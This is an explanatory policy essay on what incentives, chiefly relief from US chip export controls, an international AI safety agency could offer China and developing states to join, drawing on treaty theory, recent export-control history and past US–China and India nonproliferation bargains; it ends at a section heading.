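# What an International AI Agency Could Offer Rival AI Powers and Developing States to Join

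## Why states would need a reason to join an AI agency

An international AI agency is a proposed body that would set safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence and check that states follow them. No body with these powers exists. Researchers, company heads and some governments have proposed versions since about 2023. Most borrow from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, or the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel. The case for an agency is that AI risks cross borders. Someone in one country could use a model built in another to design a biological weapon, and a system its developers can no longer control could do damage almost anywhere. One government's rules give its citizens only limited protection if developers elsewhere ignore them.

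No government has to join. Treaties bind only the states that accept them, and membership in an agency that inspects and forbids things is a burden. Whoever sponsors the agency has to tell each government what it would get in return, and the answer depends heavily on the government. A rival AI power is a state that can build the most advanced ("frontier") models itself and competes with the state making the offer. For the United States this chiefly means China, and for China it means the United States. A developing state here means a low- or middle-income country that does not build frontier models. China trains its own AI engineers, so it has little need for a foreign training program. Malawi would gain nothing from permission to buy a hundred thousand advanced chips, because it could neither pay for them nor power them.

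### What the agency would do

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho and colleagues (2023) divided the possible rule-making jobs into setting safety standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance through audits and licences, and controlling inputs such as chips and models. They were most confident about the first two, and listed monitoring and input controls only as "maybe" for the goal of safe development. They also named getting states to take part as one of the main challenges for such a body. They left that challenge open, apart from a suggestion they called speculative, that shared access to frontier AI could draw states in.

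Other proposals are much firmer about control, and most start from compute, the computing power used to train and run models. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in data centres, and a few companies make those chips, so compute is easier to count than skill or data. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetical operation. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* and found that most would regulate any model whose training takes more than a set number of FLOP. The thresholds range from 10²¹, in a draft by the campaigners Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, in a plan by the group PauseAI. The European Union's AI Act already uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk".

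An agency could enforce such a line in several ways. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose that it certify states and leave companies to their own governments. The agency would check whether each country's regulator applies the common standards, and members would restrict trade with countries that fail. Under other designs, inspectors would visit data centres to see which chips are there and what they are running. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) would audit the models, security and management of any developer above the line, and could order the developer to pause if the risk looked unacceptable.

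The tests are weak. Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK's institute has said its evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A government that joins today would accept inspections whose protective value nobody can measure well.

### What membership would cost

For a rich state, the expense is probably the smallest drawback of joining. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's costs some hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which would be split among members. For a poor state, the burden would be domestic. It would need a regulator whose staff can interpret model evaluations, and those people could earn several times as much at a technology company.

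Losing secrecy is a bigger drawback of joining, mostly for powerful states. An inspector who can confirm that nobody is running a forbidden training job in a data centre also learns roughly how much compute is there, and may learn which military or intelligence work shares the building. Ho and colleagues expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they thought the major powers might still share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

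Members would also give up some freedom to develop AI. Some of the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set a second threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may train models. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty sets it at 10²³ FLOP and bans all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, so a member would give up national control over training even a model of that size. Drafters expect to lower the thresholds over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, and Miotti and Wasil would have members meet at least once a year to review theirs. For the United States or China, that is an open-ended commitment to restrain its most valued industry. A state whose largest machine could not reach any of these thresholds would lose nothing now, but it would give up an option for later, and some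 governments will care about that on principle.

### Offers, penalties and linked bargains

An inducement is a benefit that a state receives on condition that it joins or complies. A side payment is an inducement in money or goods for a state that would otherwise lose by joining. The standard example is the fund under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Richer members pay into the fund to cover poorer members' costs of giving up the chemicals. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett credits much of the treaty's success to the fund combined with the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members. He argues more broadly that because no world government will enforce a treaty, the treaty has to make joining and complying each state's own best choice.

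Governments dislike paying each other in cash, and voters dislike it more. Robert Tollison and Thomas Willett argued in *An Economic Theory of Mutually Advantageous Issue Linkages in International Negotiations* (1979) that linking two issues can replace a side payment. Suppose a safety agreement is worth +10 to state A and −4 to state B, while a trade agreement is worth −3 to A and +8 to B. Either agreement alone would leave one state worse off, and that state would block it. Together they are worth +7 to A and +4 to B, so both states have a reason to sign. James Sebenius warned in *Negotiation Arithmetic* (1983) that adding issues can also wreck a deal. If a third issue worth −8 to A and +1 to B is added, A's total falls to −1 and A would reject the package.

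An offer makes membership more attractive, while a penalty, such as a ban on selling chips to non-members, makes staying out worse. The political scientist David Baldwin pointed out in 1971, in *The Power of Positive Sanctions*, that a sponsor must deliver what it promised when a promise succeeds, whereas it must carry out a threat or back down when the threat fails. So a sponsor will be tempted to threaten weak states, which will probably give way, and to offer rewards to strong ones. Whether a measure is an offer or a penalty is not always clear. If Washington offered to lift its export controls on AI chips (rules that require a licence for sales or forbid them), Americans would see a reward, while Chinese officials would see the end of a penalty.

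Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach found in *Situation Structure and Institutional Design* (2001) that states that harm each other in much the same way tend to write narrow agreements, in which each agrees to stop if the others do. When the harm runs mainly one way, such a deal gives the state causing it no reason to stop, so the agreement needs an incentive from outside the issue. Victims tend to coerce that state if they are strong and have to offer it rewards if they are weak.

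AI creates both mutual and one-sided dangers between states. The United States and China can each endanger the other with a careless or hostile system, so a promise of mutual restraint has some value to both. Either could also endanger a developing state, which poses almost no such danger in return. A government that trains no frontier models has no restraint of its own to offer in exchange.

### The joining condition

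The comparison that a government makes can be put as an inequality. It joins if

p × V + S + X > C + L

where:

- V is the value of the offer, and p the chance that the sponsors deliver it;
- S is the safety that the state gains only by joining;
- X is the cost of exclusion that it avoids, such as a trade ban on non-members;
- C is the cost of compliance: fees, a regulator, audits, disclosure;
- L is the strategic loss, meaning whatever ground the state gives up to competitors by holding back or by letting inspectors see too much.

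S needs the most care. If a government makes its own laboratories safer, it gains from that whether or not it belongs to an agency, so the gain does not count. What counts is the restraint of others, and only the part of it that would not happen otherwise. If B is what the restraint of other states is worth, and joining raises the chance of that restraint from q₀ to q₁, then

S = (q₁ − q₀) × B

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the parts combine. They are in billions of dollars a year for the rival power and millions for the developing state.

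| | Rival AI power ($bn) | Developing state ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| V, value of the offer | 60 | 100 |
| p, chance of delivery | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| B, value of others' restraint | 100 | 500 |
| q₁ − q₀, effect of joining on that restraint | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| S, safety gained only by joining | 40 | 1 |
| X, exclusion avoided | 5 | 20 |
| C, compliance cost | 10 | 30 |
| L, strategic loss | 80 | 10 |
| **Gains (p × V + S + X)** | **75** | **81** |
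| **Losses (C + L)** | **90** | **40** |

The rival power stays out because its gains from joining total 75 and its losses total 90. The agency's sponsors could close the gap by raising their offer from 60 to 90. They could also keep the offer at 60 and make it more believable, since the power joins once p, the probability it gives to the offer being delivered, passes 0.75. Or they could reduce L, for instance by binding themselves to the same rules, since a power loses less ground when its competitor also holds back. If the safety benefit S were zero, the power would still stay out even if the offer of 60 were certain to arrive, because its gains would total only 65.

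The developing state joins, and would do so even if it thought the promise had only a one-in-five chance of being kept. Without the offer, its gains drop to 21 against losses of 40, so it stays out. The restraint of others is worth 500 to it, more than every other number in its column combined, but this gives it little reason to join because it expects almost all of that protection either way.

Governments do not decide by adding up columns like this. Ministries disagree, and a president may care more about prestige or an election than about anything in the table. The terms also affect each other, since chips sent to a rival as part of V may raise the sender's own L. The inequality still helps identify which term an offer is meant to change.

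### Whose joining changes what others do

The difference between 40 and 1 in the safety row explains most of what follows about offers. Safety from AI accidents and misuse is what economists call a public good: when the United States and China restrain dangerous training runs, people in Lagos and Lima are safer too, even if their governments did not sign. Safety is therefore a reason to join only for a state whose decision changes what others do. Rival AI powers are in that position, because neither is likely to accept limits that the other escapes, but developing states seldom are.

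The distribution of compute illustrates the imbalance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) presents a dataset of about 500 large AI computing clusters. Measured by computing performance, the United States had about 75 per cent of the total and China about 15, leaving about a tenth for all other countries, including rich ones. The figures date from March 2025 and cover an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, so the exact shares could be some way off. However, an error large enough to give an average low-income country a significant share seems very unlikely.

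A middle-income state does change other countries' options by joining if foreign companies have built large data centres there or smugglers pass restricted chips through it. If enough developing states joined as a bloc to raise the chance of restraint by more than four percentage points, the state in the table would also join without being offered anything. A treaty that takes effect only after a fixed number of ratifications makes use of this group effect, because each of the last few ratifications matters a lot to whether the treaty takes effect.

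An agency could perhaps ignore most developing states in its first years, and some proposals would begin with the United States and China and let others follow. But a developer can move to a non-member state to escape the rules, and the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling, so someone could do dangerous work in a growing number of countries. It is easier to bring developing states in before they reach that point. Their share of the extra safety will not persuade them to join, so the agency has to offer them something else they want.

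### Where governments stood in late 2026

The heads of two leading American AI companies asked the UN Security Council for common rules at a high-level meeting on AI and international security, held at France's initiative on 23 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for shared standards for measuring models' capabilities and risks, and for fast reporting of incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic called first for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and then for systems that would let states evaluate and verify frontier capabilities.

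Their own government took the opposite line. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that "a prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator", as MeriTalk reported in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He wanted governments to build their own expertise and to cooperate by sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. The position was a year old by then: the Arms Control Association, in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, quotes Kratsios rejecting "centralized control and global governance of AI" at an earlier Council meeting. President Trump repeated it in November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, where he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the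 term that Trump wants in place of "AI".)

China's foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, Yeni Şafak reported in *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In a speech aimed largely at developing states, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony", according to dpa-AFX in *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'*. Fu also called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, but that falls well short of agreeing to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres.

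Other members split along similar lines. France urged states to write rules together within the UN and strengthen oversight, while Russia insisted that each state should decide its own controls (Shang and Tan, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, Xinhua, 2026). Secretary-General António Guterres went further than most governments on 24 November, asking for a multilateral framework "backed by credible and independent oversight" (*UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, Xinhua, 2026).

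Washington and Beijing have a formal AI dialogue, but it sets no rules and gives no one a way to check compliance. They agreed on it around Trump's visit to China in May 2026, the South China Morning Post (2026) reported, and the Chinese commerce ministry says a first exchange took place during the September trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two official texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House calls it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing an "AI Dialogue". In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing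 advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Both governments had promised another exchange in or by November, but press coverage up to early December reported none.

Either the United States or China may be the reluctant power, but judging by its public statements, the American government looks harder to win over at present. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States leads China "by a lot" and dismissed warnings of catastrophe, as MeriTalk reported. On that view, L in the inequality is large and B is small. If the rival power's B in the table is reduced from 100 to 20, S falls to 8, and even a guaranteed offer of 60 is far from enough.

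China risks little by supporting a UN role while no agency exists to inspect anything. A binding limit might keep it in second place, and inspectors would see how much compute it has and where. China also has grounds for a low p. The week the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips remotely, as Mint reported in *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. American policy has reversed before, and a new administration in 2029 could value an agency that this one rejects. Beijing would then have to decide whether to follow through on the support it expressed in New York.

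## Relief from chip export controls

The most obvious offer the United States could make to China for joining an AI agency is access to American chips, which Washington began restricting in October 2022. According to Chris McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chinese companies and officials have repeatedly called the restrictions the biggest single constraint on their country's AI development. McGuire led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. He opposes trading chip access for China's membership. Whether he is right depends partly on what Washington still restricts, and that has changed several times in two years.

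### What the controls cover in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls and issues the licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, sets out the current policy on chips for China. BIS now judges each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance combines how many operations the chip performs each second with how precise they are, and memory bandwidth is the speed at which the chip reads its memory. For other chips, BIS presumes denial. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall below both thresholds, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits.

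An exporter who wants an H200 licence has to show that American buyers will not wait longer for their orders, and that total shipments to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of what US customers have received. An independent American laboratory has to test samples of the chips. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the usual bans on military users still apply. None of these conditions concerns the safety of the models that the buyer will train, so Washington already lets China buy some advanced chips without a safety commitment.

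BIS has tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment in several steps. In October 2023 it closed loopholes in the original rules, as the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained in *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. In December 2024 it added more tools and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. BIS's stated aim was to impair China's ability to make chips for advanced weapons and AI (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

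BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. It added 140 names in December 2024, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*. In September 2025 it extended the list to affiliates, broadly companies at least half-owned by a listed firm. Six weeks later BIS (2025) suspended that extension for a year, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. Since November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required licences for overseas data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

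### Two years of reversals

Nvidia designed the H20, a much slower chip, to fit under the earlier limits on sales to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped the sales by requiring a licence for them. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15 per cent of the revenue in return. Beijing then warned state-linked companies against buying from Nvidia and urged them to use Huawei's chips. Quartz's *Trump says Nvidia can't sell China its best AI chips* reports that by October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was saying the company's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 per cent to zero.

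On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 if the US government received 25 per cent. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, estimates in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) that the chip is nearly six times as powerful as the H20. The January rule put the policy into effect. The US government collects its share as a tariff when the chips, made by Taiwan's TSMC, pass through the United States. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

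Nvidia said on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping H200 chips to China and had no plans to resume, Republic World reported in *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. The company gave no reason, but Beijing had been refusing large-scale imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval.

That same week Trump told Fox News that he would allow sales of Blackwell chips "in two years or three years", once Nvidia had something better, according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. His term ends in January 2029, about two months into that window.

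Congress may close off this option sooner. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence package, though neither chamber had yet passed the final text. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences for China much as it can block arms sales. The Chip Security Act would require advanced processors to report their location, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing chipmaking tools in China. The bills gained support from a scandal over Nvidia's ties to a Singapore-based customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

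### What relief could consist of

The simplest form of relief is a licence to buy older chips. Washington can refuse the next licence at any time, but it cannot take back chips that have arrived, and these stay useful for several years. Haydn Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that this matters less than it seems, because each generation of chips goes out of date so fast that nobody can stockpile for long, and a buyer that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones.

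Rented compute is much easier to withdraw than exported chips. A cloud provider can see how much computing a customer uses and can close the account in an afternoon, leaving the customer with any models it has trained but no hardware. For the same reasons, a Chinese laboratory would rather own its chips. If it rented, its code and data would sit on foreign servers, and a dispute over Taiwan could end its access halfway through a training run.

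Washington could also sell chips with controls built in. Belfield describes checking a chip's location by sending it a cryptographic challenge and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip 5,000 kilometres further away than it should be would answer at least 50 milliseconds late. The check would expose a chip that had moved from Malaysia to Shanghai. It would be much worse at detecting a chip licensed for a commercial data centre near Beijing but moved to a military one 30 kilometres away, because the reply time would differ by only about a third of a millisecond. This kind of diversion is the main worry when the approved buyer is Chinese.

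Belfield also discusses chips with limited networking, which a buyer could not join into the large clusters that frontier training needs, and chips that slow down or stop unless the seller keeps renewing a certificate after delivery. Few governments would want their AI industry to run on chips that a rival can switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia because it suspected that the H20 had such a back door.

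Relief on chipmaking tools would be the hardest to reverse. A lithography machine can produce chips for a decade or more, and the engineers who run it would keep what they learned even if controls returned. The seller has some leverage through spare parts and servicing, which is why the Match Act targets them. The United States could not grant this relief alone, because Dutch and Japanese companies make many of the critical machines and their governments would have to agree.

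Washington can remove firms from the Entity List with one notice in the Federal Register and put them back with another. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), warns that the suspended affiliates rule could return without further notice. Beijing knows this. Relief that Washington can easily undo is safer to give but worth less to China, because p, the chance of delivery, is low.

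### What 600,000 chips would be worth

If Nvidia had a licence for 600,000 H200s, the number waiting in Hong Kong, the 50 per cent cap would let it ship them only if American customers had received 1.2 million.

The share of China's supply this would make up depends on how many chips China makes itself, which outsiders do not know well. McGuire estimates Chinese output in 2026 at about 2 per cent of the AI computing power that American firms produce. If American output is 20 million H200-equivalents, a round number chosen for illustration, Chinese output is 400,000. Tripling that for a high estimate gives 1.2 million.

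Turning chips into months takes one more assumption, about how fast the compute behind leading models grows. Belfield thinks training runs could grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and 2030. That is a little under fourfold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer that suddenly has four times as much is a year ahead of where it would have been, and in general

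months gained = 12 × log(1 + N/S) ÷ log 4

where N is the number of licensed chips and S is what China would have had that year without them.

| | Low Chinese output | High Chinese output |
|---|---|---|
| Home-made supply, S | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Licensed chips, N | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Licence as share of the year's total | 60% | 33% |
| Growth in that year's supply | 2.5 times | 1.5 times |
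| Months gained, at most | 7.9 | 3.5 |

McGuire thinks China is about eight months behind, so under the low estimate this one licence could erase nearly the whole American lead. This is an upper bound because Chinese companies would use many of the chips to serve customers instead of training models, they already own chips from earlier years, and good algorithms and engineers matter too.

S should also include the American chips that China smuggles or rents, which makes the licence's effect much smaller. McGuire says that much tighter controls could stretch the lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. The formula implies that, for compute alone to do that, China's supply would have to fall to between a third and a sixth of its present level. His numbers are therefore consistent only if American technology now provides most of China's compute. If tighter controls would leave China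 with just its own 400,000 chips, its present supply must be between 1.3 and 2.5 million, and the licence would add only about two to three and a half months.

Actual sales have been much smaller. At $24,000 a chip, the $2.4 billion Nvidia received in the autumn quarter would have bought 100,000 H200s. Counting only domestically made supply, that comes to about two months under the low estimate and less than one month under the high estimate.

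### The case for trading relief

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, a plan for using chips as an incentive, copies the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of that treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states without IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state until the AI agency found it compliant with the agency's safeguards.

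The plan needs few participants, because many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, all based in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. It would not affect ordinary trade, since the chips in question make up less than 1 per cent of even high-end chips. Belfield proposes building it in stages over years. The first stage is a registry of who owns which advanced chips, which could start with reports from six companies. Random audits and security features in the chips themselves would follow. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the final stage.

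He concedes that the arrangement would encourage smuggling and home-grown chip industries, and that it might look like the nuclear treaty's division between haves and have-nots. On China, he argues that his agreement would improve on the controls of the time, which cut off all access, because it would let a state regain access if it can give verified assurances.

Belfield described his plan for a Secure Chips Agreement in September 2024. Since January 2026, BIS has been willing to license H200 sales to buyers that give no assurances about AI safety. The agreement would therefore now have to offer China something better, or the United States would have to cut off H200 sales and then offer to resume them. Belfield thought an agency was more likely to start with American allies and without China. His plan would appeal most to countries like the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which both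 buy many advanced chips.

There is also a commercial argument for relief. Huang argues that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to improve its chips. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, calls this the strongest argument against the hawks. When BIS opened H200 sales, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said in a BIS press release that they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". If that is right, the United States gives up very little by granting relief, but it also gains little leverage, because Beijing need not make concessions for something that Washington wants to do anyway.

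### The case against

McGuire's main claim is that Chinese leaders worry far more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists misusing a model, and that they treat safety talks as a way to get technology. As evidence, he cites the official dialogue of 2024, where the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks and China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also considers China's record on arms control poor and doubts that anyone could verify a deal.

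He concludes from this that relief would backfire, because China would have less reason to accept limits if it were catching up. He would keep chips out of the talks and tighten the controls as far as possible. If Chinese leaders saw the gap widening and feared American AI systems, they might accept limits on themselves in exchange for even modest limits on the United States. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union never helped each other's nuclear weapons programmes.

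Jack Burnham's FDD brief responding to the H200 announcement makes a more concrete objection. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was reporting that a lack of computing power held back its models, and the H200 is far better than anything China makes. China's military already uses DeepSeek's models in its hospitals and is adding AI to its autonomous weapons. Burnham also thinks the sale set a bad precedent for later negotiations. That worry has proved justified, since anyone who now offers China H200s in return for inspections is offering something China has already had without inspections.

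McGuire's strategy might persuade Beijing to negotiate by extending the American lead to two years, but Washington would then have even less reason to negotiate than it sees now, with a lead of eight months.

### How much China wants the chips

Beijing's conduct complicates both sides of this argument. If chip access were its overriding aim, as McGuire suggests, it would not have left 600,000 H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse. Republic World reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained only about 10,000 of the chips. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

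Chinese companies behave differently from their government. After BIS restricted rented compute in November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. The same article describes research that found numerical "fingerprints" suggesting that developers trained leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, on banned Blackwell chips. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), the analyst Gregory Allen said that billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips have reached China, including military research bodies. This smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want the chips.

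Chinese companies want the chips badly, but their government cares more about building an industry that no foreigner can cut off. Selling China older chips under revocable licences helps Tencent this year but slows Huawei, which is a poor trade for planners who expect US policy to reverse again. They would probably value access to chipmaking tools much more, but that is the relief Washington is least able to take back.

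### Relief already has other buyers

Washington is already giving China relief from chip controls and entity listings in exchange for trade concessions. China first restricted exports of some rare earths, the metals used in magnets for cars and weapons, in April 2025. BIS published the affiliates rule on 30 September, and China greatly widened its rare-earth controls in October. Trump and Xi met that autumn, and both sides then backed off. Crowell & Moring describe this as a direct exchange, in which the US suspended the affiliates rule in return for China easing its rare-earth restrictions.

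In November 2026 the two governments renewed the exchange for only two months. BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and China extended its rare-earth waivers to the same date, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China also extended the suspension of its export controls on 16 American organisations by two months, citing the latest round of trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

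This episode counts against maximum pressure. Washington tightened one list, China retaliated by restricting exports of minerals that American factories need, and within six weeks Washington had suspended the tighter rule. McGuire's plan to close every loophole would probably provoke similar retaliation. China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to the November rule on rented compute, without specifying them.

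An AI agency would therefore have to compete with trade negotiators, who are using the same relief as a bargaining chip. Suppose the United States promised to take some Chinese firms off its lists if China admitted inspectors, and China later turned the inspectors away. If the United States put the firms back, China might cut off magnets to American carmakers, who would quickly complain to the president. China could also use trade to draw the United States into an agency that Washington dislikes, and its most valuable offer may be a long-term guarantee of rare-earth supplies.

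### Missiles, satellites and reactors

The United States has traded technology for Chinese restraint before. In June 1991 it put sanctions on two Chinese state companies for helping Pakistan acquire M-11 missiles. China promised that November, and confirmed in writing the next February, that it would follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group of suppliers that restricts exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Washington lifted the sanctions in March 1992. In August 1993 it imposed new ones after concluding that China had sent M-11 equipment to Pakistan, which held up American satellites due to fly on Chinese rockets. The new sanctions ended after a joint statement of 4 October 1994, in which China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles that met the regime's payload and range thresholds.

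In 1998 the Clinton administration considered wider space cooperation with China if it joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, but China did not join. On 21 November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and to publish a list of controlled exports. In exchange, Washington waived sanctions for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran and agreed to process satellite licences again. On 1 September 2001 Washington sanctioned another Chinese company over missile parts for Pakistan, and the satellite licences stopped. China published its list in August 2002.

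Shirley Kan's Congressional Research Service report *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* tracks these exchanges. China stopped selling complete missiles, but its companies went on supplying parts and know-how. In *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), the political scientist Evan Medeiros gives American policy much of the credit for the change in Chinese behaviour. That seems fair, but the change took a decade, and Washington made concessions several times in return for versions of the same promise. No inspectors checked the pledges, so each side could argue about what had happened, and Washington relied on China's word when it lifted sanctions.

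The satellite trade itself leaked technical knowledge to China. After Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, engineers from the manufacturers, Hughes and Loral, helped work out why. In 1999 a House committee under Christopher Cox concluded that this help had made Chinese rockets, which share technology with missiles, more reliable. Congress had already taken satellite licensing away from the Commerce Department in 1998. The three bills now in the defence package follow a similar pattern, in which a scandal over a company's exports leads Congress to take back discretion that a president was using for diplomacy.

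India got a better-designed bargain. It had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, who control most of the world's nuclear trade, would not sell it reactors or fuel. In a joint statement of 18 July 2005, India agreed to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civil ones under IAEA safeguards, and President Bush agreed to seek changes to American law and the group's rules. Under its separation plan of March 2006, India would place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards in stages by 2014. Congress passed the enabling Hyde Act in December 2006. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, the suppliers' group exempted India on 6 September, and the agreement between India and the United States entered into force in December.

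India kept its side of the deal, and by the end of 2014 the 14 reactors were under safeguards. It also bought badly needed uranium abroad. American companies gained much less. Fifteen years after the deal, none had built a reactor in India, partly because of a 2010 Indian liability law. Critics objected that imported fuel for civil plants would free India's own scarce uranium for bombs, since eight reactors and the fast-breeder programme stayed outside the safeguards. Pakistan cited that imbalance when it blocked talks on a treaty to end production of bomb material.

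The Indian deal had a verifiable list of sites and gave each side something at each stage. India also insisted on protection against a fuel cut-off, and the safeguards agreement mentions India's right to take "corrective measures" if foreign supplies fail. China would surely want a similar clause for chips. The comparison is limited, though, because Washington was courting India as a partner against China and so did not mind making India stronger. An equivalent AI deal, with inspectors in Alibaba's data centres but not the army's, would also leave out the compute that worries Americans most.

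### Cost, credibility and spread

Relief would shorten the United States' lead in AI, though the sales themselves would bring in money. The loss depends heavily on the form of relief. A year of rented compute under a licence, or a batch of 100,000 old chips, would shorten the lead by a month or two at most. Advanced chipmaking tools could shorten it by several years over time, because they raise Chinese output every year afterwards. A sponsor could limit the loss by starting with chips, which lose value as they age, and releasing them in instalments as inspections go ahead, so that each side risks only one instalment at a time.

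Credibility is the bigger difficulty. Between April 2025 and November 2026 Washington banned the H20, allowed it, allowed the H200, restricted rented compute and floated sales of Blackwell chips. A Chinese official could not have safely planned a five-year data centre around any one of those decisions. The AI Overwatch Act would make it harder for a president to make new promises, but it might make those promises more credible. If Congress had the power to block a chip deal and let it stand, the next president would find it harder to cancel. An offer from the White House alone is probably worth little to Beijing before 2029. Penalties fixed in advance for broken conditions could also raise trust, provided the promised benefits were just as automatic.

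China's commitment is also in doubt. It could import chips for a few years, use that time to build its own chip industry, and leave the agency once it no longer needed imports. Relief from chip controls gives China a reason to stay only while Huawei is behind, so if a deal takes five years to negotiate, the relief may no longer be worth anything to China.

The risk of spread extends beyond China's army. Several leading Chinese developers publish their model weights, so models trained on licensed chips can become available to anyone with an internet connection, including people in countries that never joined the agency. Location checks and customer screening do not prevent this. A licence would also need to require that models trained on the chips go through the agency's tests before anyone releases the weights. BIS does not currently require this, and an agency that could secure the condition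 in exchange for chips would gain a safeguard that neither current sales nor a total ban provides.

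## A say in setting the rules

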